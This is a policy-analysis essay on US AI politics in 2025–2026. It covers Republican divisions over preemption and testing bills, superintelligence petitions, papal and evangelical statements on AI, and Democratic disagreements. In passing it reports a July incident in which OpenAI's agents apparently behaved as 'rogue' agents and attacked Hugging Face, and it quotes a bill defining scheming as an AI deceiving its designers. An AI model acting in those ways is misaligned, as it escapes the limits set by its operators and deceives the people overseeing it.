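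Pursuing both parts of the plan together is also difficult because a global pause would need China's consent, and the Chinese government regards the chip controls as an attempt to hold the country back. It might accept a pause if the United States lifted the controls. It might equally conclude that the United States would use any pause to lock in its lead. The Soviet Union thought the same about the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy.

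## 2025 and 2026: Republicans divide, and left and right sign together

Trump's AI race with China suits the technology investors in his coalition much better than the populists. The investors, some of whom have advised his White House, want as few rules on AI as possible, while populists such as Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley think the AI companies already have too much power. In 2025 the two groups began fighting openly over AI, and some of the populists signed public demands alongside people on the left.

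### Investors and populists

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) calls these camps the Tech Right and the MAGA Populists. Gage writes that the Tech Right expects AI to bring abundance, thinks regulation protects big incumbents and helps China, and wants one federal law to replace state laws. The investors also have a lot of money to spend. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

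The MAGA Populists had no super PAC money of their own in the 2026 midterms, but they have the audience of Bannon's *War Room* show and a few senators who are eager to attack technology companies.

The camps disagree about whose warnings to trust. In September 2026 the heads of several leading labs called for a slower pace. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, replied that they could slow down without having Washington force their competitors to do the same (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated the argument and rejected an emergency moratorium. Sacks's argument is a fair test of the labs' sincerity, since any of them could delay its next model. But a lab that slows down alone loses customers to the others, which is a good reason to want one rule for all of them.

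Hawley does not trust the labs or their promises. That month he sent OpenAI 16 questions about a July incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behavior. At a hearing on September 30, he proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) said this put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

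### A test with no pass mark

Hawley introduced his most ambitious proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, with Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat, on September 29, 2025. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from President Biden's executive order. Developers would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model itself. Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

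The program would test for several dangers, including "scheming behavior," which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would recommend permanent rules, which could include licenses. Officials would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. These would include "potential nationalization," an option rarely found in Republican bills.

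Yet the bill sets no standard for systems to meet. A developer complies by participating and supplying information, so it could receive an alarming report and release the system anyway. The ban on release also covers only access outside the company, not training or internal use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, welcomed the bill as a first step but criticized this gap. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argued that a superintelligent system could threaten everyone before any customer used it.

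Another weakness is the bill's threshold, which, like any fixed limit on computing power, would become less effective each year. The energy secretary could change it only if Congress enacted a resolution approving the change. The bill would give the government information it could later use to justify a pause, but it would not impose one.

### The fight over preemption

The two camps clashed over a different question, whether states could regulate AI at all. The Tech Right wanted preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws, because companies would otherwise have to follow many sets of rules, some written by Democrats in California.

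In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's large tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year bar on enforcing state laws that regulated AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later admitted that she hadn't known about this provision when she voted for the bill. She said she would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the bar as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did child-safety groups and musicians who feared AI copies of their voices. Bannon campaigned against the provision on his show. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, abandoned it about a day later and proposed deleting the provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to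 delete it, with Cruz in the majority and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The opposition was weaker than the count makes it look. Many of those 99 senators had been ready to pass the provision inside the larger bill, but after Cruz's compromise collapsed they had nothing to gain by defending it. Republican leaders' failure to hold enough of their own members before the vote is more revealing.

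Republican lawmakers tried again within five months to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language in November, and that House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. According to Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels'*, a White House plan against state AI rules leaked and then stalled, with Republicans divided over it. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill.

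Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told agencies to withhold some federal money from them. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. That overstates its legal force, because a president cannot repeal a state law, and a state willing to fight in court and risk the money can keep enforcing its law. They argued more convincingly that Trump had served economic elites at the expense of the consumers his movement said it represented, and that local opposition to data centers might divide his coalition.

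By 2026, supporters of preemption had begun to offer concessions. In June, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, subject the leading labs to audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

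In early December 2026, states could still regulate AI. California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, had been in force since January, and a similar New York law was due to take effect at the start of 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the midterms to leave this patchwork in place but thought they could bring a federal standard. Preemption could therefore return in exchange for federal safety rules, a deal that populists would find harder to oppose than a ban on state laws with nothing in return.

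### Four votes to block, thirteen to pass

The populists stopped preemption twice in Congress but could not pass a bill of their own, largely because passing one required more Republican votes. In July 2025 Republicans held 53 Senate seats. All 47 senators on the Democratic side opposed preemption, so four Republicans were enough to remove it from a budget bill. Most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Hawley's bill would have needed 13 Republicans even with every Democrat behind it. Overriding a veto would have taken 20 Republican senators, as well as two-thirds of the House.

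The opponents of preemption also did not have to agree on anything else. Democrats wanted states to regulate companies, governors wanted to keep their powers, and Blackburn wanted to protect children and Nashville's songwriters. A coalition like that can remove a provision from a bill, but if its members had to write a law, they would soon disagree about who should regulate AI and for what purpose.

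A bill can't get a vote unless a leader schedules one. The Senate sent Hawley's bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote almost a year later. At the time, Johnson was signaling that the House would do nothing on AI before the November election.

John Thune, then the Senate majority leader, was more open than Johnson to some regulation. He worked with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. But Thune wanted a "light touch," and even as majority leader he could not overcome the threat of a veto.

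### The Superintelligence Statement

While these bills were pending, the Future of Life Institute was collecting signatures from both ends of the political spectrum for a one-sentence statement, which it published on October 22, 2025. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that companies could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in."

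The institute had also organized the 2023 letter, but this time it did not ask for a pause. In the institute's release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That reading is generous, since the proposal calls for a "prohibition," but it may explain why people who had avoided the 2023 letter signed this one.

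The signers included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Evangelical leaders and an AI adviser to the Pope also signed. The Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures by June 2026, about four times as many as the pause letter had.

Almost none of the well-known signers held office. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counted seven former members of Congress from both parties and mentioned no current ones. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, listed Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat, as a signer. In his quoted comment, Beyer said that developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger" of superintelligence, but he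 did not endorse a prohibition. Neither the institute nor Mowshowitz named any sitting Republican in Congress among the signers.

The institute's donors also affect how Republicans receive the group. Reuters reported that its early supporters included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and technology investor. Its largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. None of them fits Bannon's idea of an ordinary American, and opponents can use that against a movement that presents itself as a revolt against technology billionaires.

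Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House, made the most serious objection. He argued that any real version of the policy would need an enormously powerful global organization, which might be worse than the danger. He also could not see how existing AI research could continue if developers had to show in advance that superintelligence was safe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

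Max Tegmark of the institute answered that people had rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had legally defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor were much easier to carry out. Mowshowitz defended the vagueness on other grounds. He thought its purpose was to let people see how many others opposed building superintelligence and then work out a policy.

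That defense is reasonable for a petition, but it leaves open who should enforce the prohibition. The signers could agree because nobody had yet asked them that. It is the hardest question for the coalition's right wing, because a prohibition that covers China would need an international agreement and inspectors. Bannon's audience has spent years hearing that international bodies threaten American sovereignty, and Trump can call the plan "globalist" as soon as someone writes it down.

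In a poll the institute published with the Statement, 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." The poll doesn't show that, because a person can dislike the status quo and still want the United States to build superintelligence first.

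### From one sentence to 33 principles

On March 4, 2026, a larger coalition announced a declaration that its members had drafted in workshops and ratified in New Orleans. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence and adds that AI systems must have off switches and must not improve themselves autonomously. Most of its 33 principles concern other issues, such as children, monopolies, privacy and jobs.

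The breadth helped attract groups that seldom work together. The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed alongside Progressive Democrats of America, two large unions, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. By early December 2026 the list had reached 908 individuals and 313 organizations. The organizations included a branch of a political party, the Arizona Green Party, but neither of the two major national parties.

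A group can endorse all 33 principles while intending to work on only one of them, so the list of endorsers is weak evidence of who would fight for the prohibition. The institute's own publicity also gave the prohibition little prominence. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) did not include it among three examples of the principles, which were no legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for some executives.

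The release named no endorser who held elected office. The longer list includes Jeff Denham, a former Republican congressman from California, and Konstantine Anthony, a city council member in Burbank. The institute was also running an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states had Senate elections in 2026, so the institute was evidently trying to reach politicians through their voters.

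It brought the two wings together in person at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke, and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, would join them. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the speakers wanted Congress to act faster to curb AI's effects.

The Assembly brought together the left and right of the public debate, but in Congress only the left followed through. Sanders could continue work on a bill he had already introduced, and *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the event. Bannon had a show but no vote in Congress, and no Republican senator made a comparable announcement.

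### What Republican critics of AI want

News coverage often groups these politicians together as AI skeptics, but their demands differ:

| Demand | Republicans who have made it | Effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A halt or slowdown | Bannon and Beck, who hold no office; Mike Rogers, who lost a Senate race in Michigan | Would stop or delay more capable systems |
| Testing, liability or shutdown rules | Hawley, Thune, Obernolte and Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas | Development continues under rules |
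| Child protection | Blackburn and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida | Mostly limits products such as chatbots |
| State powers | The 17 governors who opposed preemption | Depends on what each state does |
| Limits or charges on data centers | Hawley and Senators Roger Marshall and Jon Husted | Might slow AI indirectly |

Some of them want several of these things. For example, Senator Blackburn's office published a draft bill that includes an evaluation program much like Hawley and Blumenthal's and a ban on AI companions for minors.

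No sitting Republican in Congress appears to have backed a pause on frontier AI by early December 2026. Brian Mast's 2023 remark that he agreed with Musk about putting on the brakes may still be the closest to an endorsement. Rogers, a Trump ally running in a swing state, went further in September 2026. He said a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. But he was a candidate, not a sitting member, and he did not say how long the slowdown should last or who should impose it.

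After the midterms, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority and called for a national moratorium on data centers. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) described this in its headline as a "push to halt AI," but he was asking for a halt to construction. Companies could still train more capable models in the data centers they already had. In earlier bills, his stated reason had been electricity prices.

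### What dissent costs

The populists have preserved the states' freedom to regulate AI, which is of some use to supporters of a pause. State laws can force companies to disclose dangers, and a national industry facing many different rules has a reason to negotiate with Congress. Hawley has also repaired working relationships with Democrats that broke down after he voted against certifying the 2020 election, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). But the populists have not passed a federal safety law, and the Republicans among them in Congress have not asked for a pause.

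Trump's opposition is a large part of the reason. On September 14, 2026, he called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" and promised that nobody would stop AI during his term. A Republican who backs a pause therefore has to tell primary voters that the president is wrong about a danger to their lives. Opposing preemption was much easier, because a senator could cite states' rights or the protection of children without mentioning Trump.

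Trump has punished dissent on other subjects. In January 2026 Hawley and four other Republican senators voted to advance a resolution limiting military action in Venezuela, and Trump said none of them should ever be elected again. Hawley switched sides within a week, citing assurances from the administration. Trump withdrew his endorsement of Greene in November 2025, and she resigned from Congress soon afterward. Their quarrel was mainly about the release of government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so it is weak evidence about AI, but her colleagues could see what might happen to them if they broke with Trump.

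The penalty for speaking about AI itself is less clear. Trump did not force Hawley to drop his investigation or his liability proposal. Rogers called for a slowdown, and a pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, still spent about $1 million supporting him. He lost, but so did many Republicans who had not called for one, so his defeat doesn't show whether the remark hurt or helped him.

Hawley can take more risks than most of his colleagues, since he won reelection in 2024 and does not face voters again until 2030. He will have to find new partners, though. Newsweek named Marshall and Husted as possible Republican allies on data centers, and both had just lost their elections.

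## 2025 and 2026: the Pope and evangelical leaders speak on AI

Scientists and nonprofits can do little to protect a Republican who contradicts Donald Trump on AI, but clergy might do more. By the Pew Research Center's estimates, about four in five white evangelical voters chose Trump in 2024, as did 55 percent of Catholics. If religious leaders told these voters that AI was moving dangerously fast, a senator who agreed would look less like a rebel. Pope Leo XIV has come close to saying so, and some evangelical leaders have warned about superintelligence, but most of what they have asked for falls short of a pause.

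### From Pope Francis to Leo XIV

In January 2025, three months before he died, Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a long note on AI by the Vatican's offices for doctrine and culture. Much of it is about how human intelligence differs from a machine's. On policy, it calls for people to remain responsible for every decision made with AI, and for regulation to hold companies accountable for the consequences. It also expresses concern about the power of a few large companies and repeats Francis's call to prohibit the use of weapons that find and strike targets without human intervention.

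The document raises the risk of extinction while discussing those weapons. It says that machines that kill precisely are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that the danger to humanity "demands serious attention." But the next paragraph calls misuse by malicious people the more immediate concern. Americans in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll had the same priorities.

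Their approach to AI also differs from a pause, which stops a system before anyone knows its effects. They would judge each application separately and respond as its effects become clearer, with families, companies and governments each acting at their own level.

Leo XIV was elected in May 2025 and explained his choice of name two days later. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Meeting with the College of Cardinals* (2025), he told the cardinals he chose it mainly for Leo XIII, who had addressed the first great industrial revolution in the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (an encyclical is a papal letter setting out Church teaching). Leo XIV said that AI was part of another industrial revolution and posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour."

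*Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter, defended private property, a living wage and the right of workers to organize, but it did not ask anyone to stop building factories. The letter eventually influenced party politics. Catholic parties in Europe drew on it, and in the United States a priest named John Ryan used it to argue for a minimum wage and later supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. But Congress did not pass a national minimum wage until 1938, 47 years after the letter, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long.

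### What the encyclical asks for

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. Popes usually leave the launch of an encyclical to others, but he presented this one himself on May 25, sharing the stage with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Leo's speech is in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

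He told the audience that AI "needs to be disarmed," and compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. By this he meant freeing AI from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death," which is milder than the abolition the comparison suggests. He said that AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone. He had heard troubling accounts of autonomous weapons that nobody could effectively control, and of algorithms that used biased data to deny people health care or jobs. He also said "Let's not fear artificial intelligence," and admitted that the Church had no technical answers.

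In his encyclical, Pope Leo asked governments for robust regulation and developers to work for the common good instead of profit, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*. He also denounced a "culture of power" behind the AI race. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), reported that he had also called for a slowdown. A slowdown is less than a pause because companies can still train more capable systems, only later. Of Leo's public statements, those on weapons come closest to calling for a ban.

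Some of Pope Leo's supporters have described his position more strongly than he has. In *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, an article for the Jesuit magazine *America*, Wysocki (2026) wrote that Leo had been talking about a pause long before the alarm of September 2026. Twelve days after the article appeared, reporters on the papal plane asked Leo what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. He could have called for a mutual pause, but instead replied that people needed to "sit down and talk about" the problem and that he was not in panic mode.

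In the same conversation he said that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" spread for financial or other gain. That was a direct answer to Trump, who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier. It also addressed a problem that the heads of AI companies can't solve themselves, which is that listeners suspect their warnings are advertising. The Pope doesn't sell AI, although critics could point to his sharing a stage with a founder of Anthropic.

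Pope Leo's statement of October 30 is his most useful one for supporters of a pause. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, reported that Leo was urging governments to move toward a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at a conference in Geneva in November. Leo also wrote that people have a responsibility to reject applications of AI "when necessary," and that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Although Leo did not draw this conclusion, someone who accepts that last claim has a reason not to build the powerful system until its makers can control it.

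Pope Leo's call to disarm AI is less specific than the American bishops' 1983 call for a halt to new nuclear weapons, which a member of Congress could compare with the resolution on the House floor. Leo's call is also much easier to agree with. Both supporters of a pause and companies that promise to keep humans in charge of their products can quote it.

### The Southern Baptists and a letter to Trump

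Evangelicals have no single authority like the Pope, so their positions come from denominations, advocacy groups and well-known pastors. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in June 2023. The delegates asked Christians not to embrace the technology uncritically or reject it in fear, and urged leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use it with great care. They did not call for a halt to AI development, although the open letter calling for a six-month pause had been published less than three months earlier.

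The Convention's public policy office had organized a longer evangelical statement in 2019. Its signers expected AI to surpass many human abilities, and they wrote that Christians need not fear the future because God already knows it. Christians who believe this can still support a pause as a precaution, but the belief makes the claim that a machine could end human history sound doubtful, or even impious, to some of the people a campaign would need to persuade.

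Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders with access to Trump, wrote to him about AI in May 2025. Moore, who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, had informally advised the first Trump White House. Rodriguez, who heads a large network of Hispanic evangelical churches, had prayed at the 2017 inauguration. They wanted the country to quickly develop AI tools that could cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. They asked Trump to consider an advisory council that would examine what AI should do as well as what it can do.

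Moore and Rodriguez said explicitly that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, not slow down. This let them warn Trump about superintelligence without asking him to give up the race with China, and he probably would not have listened otherwise. But their position did not address the hard problem of deciding where the tools end and the uncontrollable machines begin, since both come from the same laboratories and much of the same research.

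Moore's organization took a firmer position in March 2026, when it endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration and its prohibition on superintelligence, though that prohibition is not a pause.

### Christians who want faster AI

Other Christians see no reason for delay. Matthew Sanders runs Longbeard, a company that makes AI products for the Catholic Church. In 2025, before the encyclical, he told Religion News Service that a pope who appealed for a halt would "basically just be wasting his time," because the United States and China were competing for AI's military and economic benefits. He added that people needed leadership from the Pope, not fear. Sanders has a business interest in AI, but members of both parties made the same argument about China in 2023. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, has helped build up Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches. People in this group see AI partly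 as a means of spreading the faith.

The investor Peter Thiel gave a religious argument against restraint. In private lectures in San Francisco in the fall of 2025, he suggested that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to stop science. According to press accounts, he named Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book had called for a worldwide halt, as an example. Thiel was the main funder of JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Few pastors preach Thiel's view, but it gives a Christian politician who opposes a pause a theological reply to the Pope.

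Some in the Tech Right have been rude to Pope Leo. In a November 2025 post, he asked the people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment. Marc Andreessen, one of the largest donors to the industry's super PACs, mocked the post in a reply that he later deleted. His reply would be a very useful example for a campaigner trying to separate religious conservatives from technology investors.

### What churches could add

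Religious leaders could be elite allies with moral authority in both parties. Brookings' *Pope Leo's moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* notes that there are 1.4 billion Catholics and that no other leader has a comparable platform, but says the effect on governments and businesses is unclear. In the United States, Catholics hold more than a quarter of seats in Congress, and Catholic voters support both parties. Leo was also popular at first, with 57 percent of Americans viewing him favorably and 11 percent unfavorably in a Gallup poll in the summer of 2025.

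Congregations are also existing networks, with buildings, mailing lists and regular meetings. Daniel Schlozman relies heavily on such networks to explain why the Christian Right became an anchor of the Republican Party. But they would help a campaign to pause AI only if church leaders were willing to use them for it. The Catholic bishops do not endorse candidates, and most pastors have more urgent subjects to preach about than AI computing thresholds.

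Access to Republicans may be the scarcest of these resources. In the May 2025 interview where he wondered whether Americans could risk a pause, Vance, a Catholic convert, said that the Church was equipped to give moral leadership on AI and the American government was not. He thereby invited the Pope's advice, at least in public. So far neither he nor Trump has changed policy because of that advice.

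Campaigners have mostly used religious leaders as signers. The Future of Life Institute put "Faith Leaders" in the headline of its press release about the Superintelligence Statement, next to scientists and artists. Ro Khanna, one of the California Democrats who asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, has cited the encyclical. Khanna is Hindu, so this is some evidence that the Pope's authority extends beyond his own church. But if the politicians who quote Leo on AI are nearly all Democrats, Republican voters may begin to see the encyclical as a Democratic document.

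### Conservative Catholics and the climate encyclical

That happened, at least in part, to *Laudato Si'*, the last encyclical on a subject that divided Americans. Pope Francis published it in June 2015, and in it he described climate change as a moral problem caused mainly by human activity and especially harmful to the poor. Conservative Catholics were caught between their church and their party, a position political scientists call cross-pressure. Several research teams measured how they responded.

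*Cross-pressuring Conservative Catholics?* (Nan Li and colleagues, 2016) draws on telephone interviews with about 2,750 American adults, including more than 700 Catholics. Roughly half were interviewed in the week before the encyclical appeared and the rest in the weeks after. Interviewers asked how serious climate change was, whether it would hurt the poor and how far people trusted the Pope on the subject. The researchers then compared responses from before and after the encyclical, and responses from people who had and had not heard of it.

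Fewer than a quarter of the respondents had heard of the encyclical, and those who had were not more concerned about climate change overall. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics tended to resolve the conflict between their religion and their party by giving the Pope less credit as an authority on climate, which allowed them to keep both.

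The study didn't randomly assign people to hear about the encyclical. Those who heard about it probably follow the news more closely, and John Zaller's work on public opinion implies that such people were already the most divided by party. So the study can't prove that the encyclical pushed conservatives away, but it does make it very unlikely that the encyclical converted many of them.

Other studies found more evidence that Francis had influenced public opinion. *The Francis Effect* (2015), by Edward Maibach and colleagues at George Mason and Yale, compared surveys from the spring and fall of that year. Worry about global warming rose by 8 percentage points among all Americans and by 11 among Catholics. Seventeen percent of Americans and 35 percent of Catholics said the Pope had influenced their views. However, people are poor judges of what has changed their minds, and Francis had also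 toured the United States in September, with extensive news coverage.

Jonathan Schuldt and colleagues (2017) avoided these problems with an experiment on a national sample of about 1,200 people. Participants who saw a photograph of Pope Francis before answering questions about climate change were more likely to call it a moral issue than those who did not, and part of the effect was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. This is the best evidence that a pope can reach the other party's voters. But the researchers measured moral beliefs within minutes of showing the photograph. They did not measure votes, or support for a policy that would require people to give something up.

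The results are consistent with each other if a pope can make an issue feel more moral as long as nobody argues against him. Outside experiments, people argued against Francis from the start. Two days before the encyclical came out, Jeb Bush, a Catholic running for the Republican presidential nomination, said, "I don't get economic policy from my bishops or my cardinals or my pope." Gallup found that the share of American conservatives with a favorable view of Francis fell from 72 percent in early 2014 to 45 percent in July 2015. His criticism of capitalism probably contributed as well. In May 2017 Francis gave Trump a copy of *Laudato Si'* at the Vatican, and eight days later Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

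### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

Evangelicals had tried something similar nine years before Francis, with better access to Republicans. In February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative. The signers included the presidents of 39 Christian colleges and Rick Warren, probably the country's best-known pastor at the time. They argued that climate change was real, that it would hit the poor hardest and that Christians had a duty to respond. They called for a federal law to cut carbon dioxide emissions through market mechanisms such as tradable permits, and promoted it with newspaper, radio and television advertisements.

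The moment looked promising. Republicans had not yet united against climate legislation, and one of its leading Senate sponsors was John McCain, who became their presidential nominee in 2008. A poll commissioned for the launch found that about two-thirds of evangelicals thought global warming was happening, and half wanted action even at a high economic cost.

In January 2006, before the initiative's launch, 22 evangelical leaders, including James Dobson of the radio ministry Focus on the Family and Richard Land of the Southern Baptists' policy office, asked the National Association of Evangelicals not to take a position on global warming. They wrote that it was "not a consensus issue" among evangelicals. The association stayed neutral, and its lobbyist Richard Cizik kept his name off the initiative, though he had worked on it. That summer, another group of evangelicals published a rebuttal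 that questioned the science and argued that limits on energy use would hurt the poor. Critics also noted that secular foundations such as Hewlett and Rockefeller had helped fund the initiative.

In 2007, Dobson and others wrote a letter about Cizik himself. They complained that his campaigning on global warming drew attention away from abortion and marriage, and suggested that he resign if he could not be restrained. The association's board stood by him, but he lost his job in December 2008 after telling a radio interviewer that his views on same-sex civil unions were shifting. The Southern Baptists passed a resolution in 2007 that urged caution about claims of human-caused warming and about proposals to limit emissions.

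In a 2009 Pew survey, 34 percent of white evangelicals said human activity was warming the earth, compared with 47 percent of all adults. That June the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions, with eight Republicans in favor, but the Senate never voted on it. The recession and the Republican reaction against President Obama did more to kill the bill than Dobson did. Still, the initiative had not given Republican senators the political cover it was meant to provide. In *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism* (2019), the sociologist of religion Robin Globus Veldman argues that leaders of the Christian Right responded to the initiative by using Christian radio and television to teach their audiences that doubt about climate change was part of being a faithful evangelical.

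The disagreement was partly about scripture and science, but the dispute over Cizik suggests that it was also about evangelicals' alliance with the Republican Party. Dobson and Land had spent decades making evangelicals essential to the party, and a cause associated with Democrats threatened that. They only had to show that evangelicals disagreed about the climate, not win the argument, because politicians could then ignore both sides.

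### AI in 2026, compared with the climate

No pollster appears to have published a survey on how American Catholics' views on AI changed after *Magnifica Humanitas*, so these earlier cases are the best guide. They suggest that the encyclical will make restraint on AI more respectable, especially among people who already lean toward it, but will convert few committed Trump supporters. They also suggest that most Americans have never heard of it.

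The 2015 climate debate may be too pessimistic a comparison, though, because Democrats and Republicans had by then been moving apart on global warming for well over a decade. On AI, the two parties' voters still had similar priorities in September 2026, and many Republicans did not know where Trump stood. A conservative Catholic who hears Leo's warning before Trump's reply is not yet pulled between the two.

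The politics of AI now have more in common with those of climate change in 2006, when Republican opinion was still unsettled. Supporters of restraint have one advantage the Evangelical Climate Initiative lacked, because nobody of Dobson's standing seems to have organized evangelicals against them. But Moore and Rodriguez never asked Trump to slow anything down, so they have not had to choose between their warning and their access to him. If they asked for a pause, other evangelicals close to the White House would have a reason to oppose them, much as Dobson opposed the initiative. Opponents could also repeat the complaint about secular money, because the Future of Life Institute, which has recruited many of the religious signers, depends on wealthy technology donors.

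Leo faces another difficulty with Republicans because he clashed with Trump over the war in Iran and criticized the administration's treatment of migrants before he contradicted the president on AI. Republicans who saw him as a political opponent by September could dismiss his view of AI along with his other views, as many conservatives dismissed Francis's view of the climate.

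## December 2025 to August 2026: Democrats disagree about AI

Unlike Republicans, Democrats in Congress could freely attack Donald Trump's AI policy. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that in January 2026 an adviser to a progressive House member said many Democrats in Congress saw AI as a winning issue. But Democrats wanted very different things from the technology. Over the next eight months, a growing number publicly supported a halt to building data centers, but almost none supported a halt to AI development.

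### Democrats who want to build

In their 2025 book *Abundance*, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argued that Democrats should cut red tape so that the country could build more housing, infrastructure and clean energy. The idea still hadn't "caught fire" in the party by August 2026, according to Axios' *The Democratic establishment's ideas deficit* (2026). But some governors with presidential ambitions had been taking a similar approach. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) reports that Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania said in September 2025 that "we will defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy," and that a month later Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan boasted that an OpenAI data center was the largest economic project in her state's history.

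People who want more apartments and power lines rarely also want to pause frontier AI, though the two positions are compatible. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a hostile account, found a "pro-AI undercurrent" in the abundance movement from the start, and faster permits would help data centers as much as housing. Centrists outside the movement also opposed stopping AI. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, warned in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century. Acharya and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Centrist group* that the centrist group Third Way called a data center moratorium "understandable" though "misguided."

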